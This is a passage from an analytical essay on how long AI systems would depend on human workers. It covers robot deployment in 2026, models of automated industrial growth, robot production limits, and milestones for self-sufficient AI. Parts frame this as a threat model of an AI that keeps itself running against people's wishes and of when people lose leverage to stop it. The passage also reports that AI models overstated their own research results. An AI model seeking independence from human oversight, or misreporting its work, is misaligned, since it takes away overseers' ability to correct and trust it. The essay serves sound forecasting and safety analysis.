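Lee's other doubt is about tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, which Cotra expects AIs to pick up through training or trial and error. Binder adds that remote jobs require it too, so an AI that could do all of them would have to be good at picking it up. Once one copy had learned something, its developers could give that knowledge to the others.

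This is a good reason to think that AIs could learn a technician's job, but it is weaker evidence of how long they would take or how many expensive machines they would ruin while learning. A trainee in a chip factory can ask the person at the next machine why the yield has dropped. An AI would learn fastest while that person was still there to answer, so any knowledge it failed to pick up before people disappeared would be much harder to acquire afterwards.

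### What robots were doing in 2026

Robots now work in factories, but mostly do narrow jobs. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes machines from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. They succeed 97 per cent of the time with one type of product and one fabric. Another company's robot taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu's general manager says humanoids can do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people.

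A robot with a 97 per cent success rate on each step would finish a 50-step job without a mistake on only 22 per cent of attempts. Binder answers that mistakes don't matter much if the AI notices them and can correct them. That is often true when the mistake is a crumpled piece of fabric, but less so when it is a technician's error on a live high-voltage line.

In an electronics factory, a robot called the G2 did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. But a robot that failed on average once in every 760 tasks would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing as well. An eight-hour trial also can't show whether the robot's joints will last a year.

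Car companies have had mixed results with humanoid robots. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW manager saying of the company's humanoids in South Carolina that "they're still slower than humans". Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, thinks simpler machines can do many of the same jobs more cheaply. The logistics firm GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Most of the recent growth in humanoid shipments has come from places such as theme parks and shops, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

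For repair work, how robots cope with unfamiliar places matters more. Figure tested this in September 2026 by sending its humanoids into 30 homes they hadn't seen before to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9 per cent.

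That is a large gain from the kind of training that Brooks criticised, so he seems to have underestimated it. But the tasks suit this training, because a robot can see whether it has gripped a towel and doesn't need to press hard or feel its way. The robots also left 44 per cent of their tasks unfinished, which would be too unreliable for repair work.

Data centres and chip factories should suit robots better than homes do, because their owners control the layout. Robots already do some of the perception work there. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries has used a four-legged robot to take temperature and vibration readings. People in chip factories now mainly install, adjust and repair equipment. These tasks are the hardest to automate, so a plant can look almost fully automated and still depend on people to do them.

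### One task in twenty

Binder doesn't think a few hard-to-automate tasks would hold back an automated economy for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people who used to do the other nineteen could move to it. By then, he expects, somebody would have automated that task too.

If each unit of output takes *h* units of human work, *L* units of available work can support at most *L*/*h* units of output. Reducing *h* from 1 to 0.05 raises the limit from *L* to 20*L*. Binder's claim assumes that a former accountant can learn the remaining task and is willing to move to where it needs doing. Lee's example of a mine in Chile makes that doubtful, but the claim still seems broadly right as an argument about growth.

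But if everyone is dead or refuses to work, *L* is zero and so is the limit, which means no lasting production is possible even if people used to do only one task in twenty. With people's cooperation, the same 95 per cent automation allows a twentyfold expansion. People forecasting growth can therefore treat the last few tasks as a detail, but whether AI could survive without people depends mainly on those tasks.

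The partly automated economy would also depend more on each remaining worker, since one person's absence would halt twenty times as much production as before. However, an AI would have fewer workers to persuade or replace.

An AI without people wouldn't have to do every task immediately. Each task has a waiting time, which is how long the system can run before the task must be done again. The AI survives only if it can get machines to do each essential task within its waiting time. That might be many years for chip-making but only minutes for repairing a burst cooling pipe, unless the site has spare capacity. Pipe repair could therefore stop the AI even if it took only a month to learn and chip-making took ten years.

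Rare tasks make it harder to judge which human work would have to be replaced. Binder weights tasks by the number of people who do them, so a task that comes up once in twenty years hardly affects his percentages. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that a self-sufficient AI population might have to protect itself against events such as geomagnetic storms, which can destroy large transformers. Replacing those transformers is a tiny share of the world's work, but a power grid may not run again until they are replaced.

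The chance that the AI can't do at least one necessary task also grows with the number of tasks. Suppose survival requires 200 kinds of task, and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of being able to do each. If these chances were independent, its chance of being able to do all 200 would be only about 13 per cent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a robot that can handle 190 unfamiliar jobs can probably handle most of the other ten. Cotra similarly thinks that specialised machines will take the easy physical jobs and general-purpose robots will take most of the rest together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

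Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the AI production stack and it won't be clear how replaceable they are. An AI would have the same difficulty because, as Heninger argued, it couldn't be sure without trying.

### Making chips in a simpler way

All of this assumes that AI would have to run something like today's industry, but it might be able to shorten the list of tasks instead.

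In the online exchange about an AI with one chip and a solar panel, the AI's defender argued that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than the real one, which companies have designed to be cheap rather than simple. The defender proposed replacing ASML's machines with electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits by moving a narrow beam of electrons across the wafer. This equipment can draw finer lines than ASML's machines and is much easier to build, but it is extremely slow. So the defender imagined square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines, which no company would pay for but an AI might build if it had no better option.

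Exposing a wafer with a single electron beam is slow. One layer takes roughly *DA*/*I*, where *D* is the electric charge that the coating needs per square centimetre, *A* is the area to expose and *I* is the current in the beam. With a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, an area of 350 square centimetres (half of a standard wafer) and a current of 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes about 40 days. ASML's best machines expose around 200 wafers an hour, so matching one of them would take nearly 200,000 electron beams. Engineers have built faster machines with many beams, but these are less simple.

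Electron beams would remove the need for ASML and for Zeiss's mirrors, but making a chip would still require pure silicon, vacuum pumps and etching gases, along with dozens of other steps. In 2021 Sam Zeloof made a chip in his parents' garage with about 1,200 transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Even for that, he used second-hand equipment and materials he had bought.

To test the idea, researchers would have to build a small production line that makes a useful processor with electron beams alone, use that line's chips to control a second line, and record everything they still had to buy. They could start now, because many universities have electron-beam machines, and an AI could help with the design. But people would do nearly all of the laboratory work, at least until robots could handle wafers, replace pumps and clean up after leaks.

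### Needing less hardware and no grid

An AI could also make do with fewer chips. Cotra suggests that AIs might first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. This is the only way to avoid replacing tasks on the list that an AI could test without physical help, because the experiments only involve training and running software. It would still need its developer's computers, or stolen ones, for the training.

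Smaller AIs wouldn't remove any task from the list, but they could delay the need for some of them for a very long time. AIs running on 1,000 chips and losing 9 per cent of them a year would need about 90 replacements annually, and a site the size of Colossus 2 has around a million chips they could use. Those chips would probably fail from age in storage long before the AIs had used them all.

Electron beams would also be a more practical way to make chips if the AIs were small enough to need few of them. If one wafer provides 30 good chips and needs 80 layers, then making 90 chips a year takes three wafers, which fewer than 30 electron beams could draw. That looks like a fairly modest requirement for keeping a small population of AIs running, although the method looks wildly impractical for supplying today's data centres. The AIs would still have to make the wafers and do all the other steps,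 and nobody has shown that AIs able to run an industry could fit on so few chips.

Solar panels and batteries could replace the grid, as they do in the story of the one-chip AI. That would remove line crews, pipeline workers and power-station staff from the list while the panels lasted. Machines would still have to fix loose connections, replace batteries and eventually make new panels, which requires glass, silver and additional pure silicon.

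Microsoft ran part of this experiment from 2018 to 2020, when it kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, where nobody could repair them. They failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. The company thought this was partly because the cylinder contained nitrogen instead of air and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. A cable from the shore supplied the electricity, so the test didn't show whether a site could power itself. A full test would run a small site on its own solar panels for several years and leave every repair to robots. People would have to build the site, and a company might well pay for this, if only to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

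### Machines that grow

The most radical way to avoid replacing the tasks on the list would be to stop using factories. Bacteria already have the closure that NASA's engineers wanted. They take in simple materials, make all their own parts and can double in number within an hour. Cotra thinks the AIs of the distant future might run inside similar microscopic machines, which would copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She doesn't rule out that very intelligent AIs could build these machines before robots had replaced human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts such machines last, after AI-directed human labour and then robot factories.

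In a less exotic version, the defender of the one-chip AI argued that growing a computer from living cells must be possible, since brains exist, and that robots could tend these computers in vats and feed them plants.

The existence of brains shows that such a computer is possible, but not that anybody could design one soon. In 2022 researchers in Australia reported that about 800,000 living brain cells in a dish had learned to play a crude game of *Pong*. People grew the cells and kept them alive. In 2016 American biologists made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism that can grow by itself in a laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did. The cell also has to get most of its nutrients ready-made. As with the vitamin problem, stripping a cell down makes it simpler but means it needs more from outside.

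Lee thinks that this path might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop, while Cotra thinks that an AI far cleverer than any person might develop it much faster. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has seen such an AI try. But some of the delay doesn't depend on intelligence. Cells take time to grow, experiments fail for reasons that no theory predicted, and each new design has to survive outside the lab. The sceptic in the one-chip exchange was willing to suppose that an AI could invent a technology that made most supply chains unnecessary, but expected it to need at least a year of real-world experiments.

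Somebody would have to do those experiments. Automated laboratories can already mix liquids, grow cells and measure the results, and an AI can send instructions to a laboratory that works for hire. But people still stock those laboratories, fix the machines when they jam and ship the samples. An AI trying to use biology to end its dependence on human workers would therefore first need several kinds of human worker.

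## Calculating how fast automated industry could grow

Even if machines could do every task that AI's infrastructure requires, AI would still need people until there were enough of those machines, and at first people would have to build them. Once industry could run without workers, it could probably double in size every year or two. But getting to that point from today's economy would take several years, even if nobody tried to stop it.

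### One factory

Imagine a factory that makes only the kind of machine it uses. Its growth rate is

*g* = *sy* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of its output that it reinvests, *y* is its yearly output per dollar of machines, and *δ* is the fraction of its machines that wear out each year.

The factory might have $10 million worth of machines, make $6 million worth of new ones a year, and lose a tenth of its stock to wear each year. If it keeps everything it makes, *g* is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year. If it sells half, *g* is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about 0.69/*g*, which is 1.4 years if it keeps everything and 3.5 years if it sells half. Because growth compounds during the year, a rate of 0.5 makes the factory 65 per cent bigger after a year rather than 50 per cent.

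Today's factories don't grow like this, because somebody has to operate the extra machines. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, it would make sense to reinvest much more.

### Many industries at once

A real factory also needs inputs such as steel, electricity and roads, and the industries that supply them need equipment too. Input-output tables show what each industry buys from the others, and they also help to count the jobs upstream of AI. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017.

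John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy like this can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. This is now called the von Neumann growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates it from three tables. *A* lists the materials and services each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output. *B* lists the buildings and equipment it must own for each dollar of yearly output, and *D* lists what it must buy each year to replace the ones that wear out. If *x* is the list of every industry's output, then

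*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

In words, all output goes into materials, replacements or new capacity, with nothing left for consumers or exports. With a single industry, this reduces to the factory formula with *s* equal to 1. With many, it can be rearranged as

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*.

Only one mix of industries solves this equation with positive output for every industry. In that mix, all industries grow at the same rate, *g*, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

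The machines that suppliers need lower the growth rate, as an invented example with two industries shows. A machine factory needs $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output, and nothing wears out, so by itself it could grow at a rate of 1 a year. But each dollar of output also takes 10 cents' worth of electricity, and power stations need $4 of machines for every dollar of yearly output. A dollar of the factory's yearly output therefore requires $1.40 of machines in total, and the growth rate falls to 1/1.4, or 0.71 a year. Binder's calculation does the same for 398 industries.

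### Binder's results

Binder finds that the American economy could grow at 0.61 a year if labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours. He then accounts for the cost of robots and computers. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, which at $30 an hour makes its work worth about $260,000 a year. He also assumes that one server with eight accelerators can replace more than a hundred workers. The server assumption depends on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. With these costs, the economy would grow at 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years.

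The result isn't very sensitive to the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years. A robot that works at a tenth of human speed costs as much per job as one that works at human speed but is ten times as expensive. Clumsy robots would therefore slow this economy's growth but not stop it, as long as they could eventually do every job.

The table adds further costs one at a time. Under "emergency" use, plants run day and night as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

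| Costs included | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, emergency use | Growth rate, no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also delivery and building delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Also some consumption by people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The growth rate of 0.56 leaves out mining costs and delays, while the rate of 0.59 includes them but is based on plants running day and night. Both give a doubling time of about 1.2 years. With all the costs and current operating hours, the rate is 0.45 and the economy takes 1.5 years to double.

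Delays reduce growth more when growth is fast, because the steel in an unfinished factory could have been used to produce something else. In the one-good case with no wear, a delay of *τ* years changes the formula from *g* = *y* to *ge*^(*gτ*) = *y*. If *y* is 0.8, a half-year delay reduces growth from 0.8 to about 0.6.

Binder gets similar rates for other rich countries from less detailed tables. With free labour, they range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, where he thinks the data are misleading. The American result therefore doesn't seem to come from an oddity of American industry.

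### Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. As a shortcut, it divided the value of a factory's physical capital by the value the factory adds each year. (Its summary table inverts this ratio, but its worked example has it right.) Forethought's figures for American manufacturing in 2022 are $5.4bn of capital and $2.6bn of output.

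Both numbers must be meant as trillions. Colossus 2 alone cost $35.8 billion, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the private buildings and equipment of all American industries at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing could plausibly account for a fifth of that. The unit error doesn't affect the ratio, which is about 2.1 years.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the doubling time, because it does not account for new factories starting to produce before the old ones have made enough to double the total. The one-good formula gives a doubling time for manufacturing of about 1.7 years, with *y* equal to 2.6/5.4, or 0.48, and 8 per cent of the capital wearing out each year. But the ratio also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on, which need a lot of capital.

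Forethought gets from two years to one by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. This assumption is no better supported than its estimate of how much AI could raise the output of human workers. Forethought's second method is to calculate how soon a $100,000 robot could pay for itself. It gets five months, or one to two years when the cost of new factories is included. That second figure falls to about a year if AI does the design and planning. But in the appendix that contains these calculations, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double in "a few years".

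Binder's calculation is the better evidence for a doubling time of about a year. Forethought's agreement adds little further evidence, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method.

### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, but it would make up 17 per cent in that mix. Construction would have to rise from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent.

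*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), in which Binder models the change, begins with a simple case. Investors put a share *i* of national output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If *c* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, this sector becomes as large as the original economy after

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gc*/*i*)

years. Binder gets about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of output, which is roughly what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing. With only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve years. A much smaller investment lengthens the wait by surprisingly little, because compounding does most of the work.

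The fuller model follows 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses them to measure the size of the whole economy. The table shows how many years utilities take to double and then to double again.

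| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours, no building delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Day and night, no delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Day and night, half-year delays, up to half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Day and night, one-year delays, up to 30 per cent invested | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

The model starts when AI can do every job and assumes that a perfect planner directs all investment. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, but companies would probably have automated a good deal before then, which would shorten the time to the first doubling. Binder expects that doubling to take four to five years under the most plausible assumptions.

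### How many robots factories could make

In the model, about 20 million robots are at work after four years if plants run day and night. Looking at actual robot factories helps show whether anyone could make that many.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also examine which parts would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but reducers are not. A reducer is a set of precise gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. Factories make about 3 million of one important type a year, and the robot in the study needs six of them. Even if robot makers got them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

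This limit can rise, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. New robot factories would also take time to build. Denain and Rivière think building one could take six to nine months in China and usually takes two years or more in the West, though an existing American car plant could be converted in six to ten months.

They then suppose that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to cause a huge surge in demand. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. By the end of 2030, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and say that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Past emergencies support some caution. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost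 nothing, despite spending almost unlimited money.

Binder cites Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 15 million robots a year as a sign that his own robot numbers are reasonable, but that is the optimistic part of Epoch AI's range. At 3 million a year, making 20 million robots would take nearly seven years. The Epoch AI study leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production later but couldn't help much until many capable robots existed.

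Production has grown quickly since the study. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the firm's third-quarter count of more than 16,000, which brings the total above 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, output for the year will be about 54,000, and production will have doubled roughly every seven months since 2025.

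Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ a lot. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The body may be counting a wider range of machines. On any of these counts, factories are still far below the reducer limit.

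Most of these robots aren't doing industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in all. More than 60 per cent were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. The firm had earlier predicted, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would take 72 per cent of the robots installed in 2027, which would be a sharp change.

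Ordinary market forecasts are also lower than Epoch AI's range. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. The two are compatible because Epoch AI estimates what factories could produce if robots suddenly became able to replace most manual workers.

### Testing the assumptions

Binder's model leaves out trade. That is accurate for the world as a whole, but a single country could grow faster by importing machines, or more slowly if others refused to sell to it. The bigger problem is that the model's table is in dollars, which treats everything within an industry as interchangeable. One of ASML's lithography machines counts the same as a set of lathes with the same total price, even though lathes can't print chips. The machinery industry could therefore double in size while chipmakers were still waiting for lithography machines.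 This makes the model more reliable for steel and buildings than for the most specialized parts of AI production.

It also assumes that industry keeps using the methods of 2017, which probably makes its growth estimate too low. Labour is expensive, so those methods save it, often by using more equipment. When Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with older tables, he finds that the von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be the better choice if the workers were cheap robots. Factories without people would also need no offices or canteens. With changes like these, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, though several of the changes are guesses about how far manufacturers could go.

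Somebody also suggested online that Binder should make everything smaller, because many industrial processes run faster on a small scale. This person roughly estimated that an industry with machines a fifth of the normal size would double every five weeks. Nobody has built such an industry, and ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way.

Energy limits growth regardless of management or design. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, which is very roughly true today, an industry powered only by such panels can't grow at a rate above 1 a year, or double in less than about eight months. In Binder's figures for emergency use, the growth rate is 0.79 with fossil fuels at today's costs but 0.45 with solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030. The economy couldn't rely on oil for long, since there isn't enough left to build five times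 today's stock of buildings and equipment.

Some economists doubt explosive growth because new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that falling research productivity weakens forecasts that AI will speed up growth by speeding up research. That is a fair reason to doubt the fastest estimates, but it doesn't affect Binder's basic result, because the economy he models grows by copying existing machines, which requires no new ideas.

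Perfect automation is the most important assumption for an AI without people, and the model doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder rightly commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The calculation shows what would follow from full automation, but the evidence about whether full automation will happen has to come from robots.

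### Whether people could refuse

Regulation could slow this growth considerably. In Binder's transition model, raising the average building delay from six months to a year adds about a year and a half to the first doubling, if up to half of output is invested. Longer permit delays would add more. But a fixed delay doesn't stop growth. If buildings came into use two years late and nothing else was delayed, the long-run growth rate in emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, which still means doubling every 1.4 years.

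Binder thinks an outright refusal would fail because some country would want the profits. Two countries that agreed to stop would also have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much, including weapons, as an otherwise equal rival. Nuclear power gives his view some support, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but China kept building new ones.

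His argument is weaker for the early years, because his claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere isn't true at present. Chinese companies made about 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, TSMC makes most of the advanced accelerators, and ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. A few governments could therefore greatly slow the start of an industrial explosion if they agreed to. They would have much less control once many countries had factories that could copy themselves.

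Refusing to build robots would also be easier than switching off AI that people already rely on, because a country that limits robot factories gives up wealth it doesn't have yet, which people usually mind less than losing what they have. Governments could still be unwilling to limit the factories for fear of falling behind a rival.

### What the delay means for leverage

An AI that only wanted to keep running would need enough machines to replace the people who support it now, but it wouldn't need a larger economy. People's leverage could therefore end before the economy doubled.

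Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people do that work. Suppose also that robots would have to take over a third of it, the work of 10 million people, while computers and fixed machines did the rest. A robot that works at human speed day and night, except for a quarter of its time spent on upkeep, does the work of about three people, so around 3 million robots would be enough. If they worked at a quarter of human speed, it would take about 13 million.

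In Denain and Rivière's scenario, manufacturers would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand began to surge. If production rose steadily to between 1.5 and 3 million a year, they would have made 2 to 3 million in total after three years. Robots as fast as people might therefore be numerous enough within about four years of the surge. Slow ones would take another three to seven years if production grew no further. These estimates are crude because the 30 million could be wrong by a factor of ten, the one-third share is an assumption, and most of the robots would belong to companies that wanted them for something else. But the estimates suggest that AI's dependence on human infrastructure could last for years after robots became capable enough to end it.

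During the first part of that period, AI could need people even more than it does now. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might move into factory jobs while the boom lasts. Those workers could in principle stop the boom, but relatively few of them would be in the robot factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A group that small could organise more easily than tens of millions of people, but it would also be easier to replace, especially since most of the jobs don't require advanced skills.

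People would easily notice the build-out, because nobody can hide twenty gigafactories or millions of robots. But they might not see it as a threat, especially if wages in construction and manufacturing were rising.

Ordinary people could lose leverage over their own governments at the same time. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which is part of why they listen to their citizens. He compares a fully automated state to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its people. If people waited until then to demand limits on AI, they would have to persuade a government that no longer needed them much either.

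## Measuring whether the dependence is shrinking

If AI stops needing people, it will probably do so gradually, and people could argue throughout about how far the change had gone. To settle such arguments, they need an agreed end point and measures of progress towards it.

### Self-sufficient AI instead of AGI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed such an end point on 5 January: AI that could go on copying itself indefinitely if everyone died.

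Cotra wanted a clearer milestone than "AGI", a term she tries to avoid. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the policy writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Cotra disagreed because it couldn't yet run a vending machine profitably, but she thought the dispute deserved little effort. Readers interpret phrases such as "virtually all" differently, but the meaning of the power staying on after a plague is fairly clear. She also thinks that many people who say AGI has arrived would find it crazy to expect self-sufficient AI within ten years, a disagreement that the term "AGI" hides.

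Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that the definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every power station with robots, but if people were still doing that work when they disappeared, the AI might not be able to build the robots in time.

"Indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard. An AI that ran for thirty years on leftover chips after humanity died out would not meet it, so an AI's failure to meet the standard doesn't mean people are safe. Cotra told Lee that weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI still needs and whether those people need special skills, would probably be more useful for policy.

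### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines three of those weaker milestones. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. The table shows a hypothetical chip factory that makes 100 wafers a day when people and AIs work together.

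| Stage | Wafers a day without people | Wafers a day without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 104 | 10 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra points out that crop yields would fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers gave up their machines, yet farm machinery isn't adequate, because it would stand idle without people. Chess is already past supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a chess computer down.

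Adequacy is less than self-sufficiency. If the factory made two wafers a day while the world's data centres wore out ten wafers' worth of chips, the AIs would gradually run out of working chips. At parity, people would still have leverage, since a strike at the hypothetical factory would cut its output by 60 per cent.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole AI production stack. That gives six milestones, with these estimates from April 2026:

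| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | About 2031 | After mid-2032 |

The parity dates are Cotra's medians, which Ryan Greenblatt quotes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. She put research adequacy "in the next couple years" and research supremacy within a year of parity. The other two entries only reflect the order of the thresholds. Greenblatt's medians for parity are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production. He counts everything needed to win a war as part of production.

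Greenblatt explains that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's overstates the wait between them. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, pushing later medians further back. He expects about 1.75 years between research parity and AI that beats top experts at everything they do remotely, although his medians are 3.5 years apart. So Cotra's dates are compatible with production parity arriving less than two and a half years after research parity.

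### Whether AI research is near adequacy

In April, Cotra thought that AI agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they could already do it adequately. She argued that this would be hard to notice because no company would hand its research over to agents that could only just manage it.

Epoch AI tested something close to this in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer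 models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

That result counts against expecting full automation soon. It doesn't refute Cotra, because adequacy requires only some progress, and the models achieved 15 per cent of a good result. Epoch AI also compared the models with a published success. Most researchers' ideas fail, so a typical human with the same budget might have fallen short too.

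The exaggerated write-ups count against her more, because in a research programme without people, each project would build on earlier results, and agents that believed false results would waste more and more of their work. A company could test whether agents would still make progress by giving them a copy of its code and some of its computers for six months, offering no help, and checking whether the models they produced were any better. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

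The evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to early dates. A small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's work for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

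Taken at face value, these figures mean that if Anthropic's old pace was 1, its new pace is 2. Without AI, the pace would fall to 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent. Research parity would therefore require agents working alone to keep up a pace above 1.2. METR didn't estimate what pace they could keep up alone, but Epoch AI's result suggests that it is well below 1.2.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's report, argues that a doubled pace of progress means AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing, and their growth rates add. If both used to grow equally fast and computing still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter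 equally in improving algorithms, tripling the pace with labour alone takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine from less simplified assumptions, and settles on about ten because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

Even a factor of ten shows only how much researchers gain from AI. A tractor can't farm alone, even though a farmer with one produces many times as much as a farmer with a hoe.

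Forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is a demanding version of research parity, since it requires that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts their model but assumes that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a result will matter in real use, because that skill is hard to train. This change moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

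### Ten years or fifty

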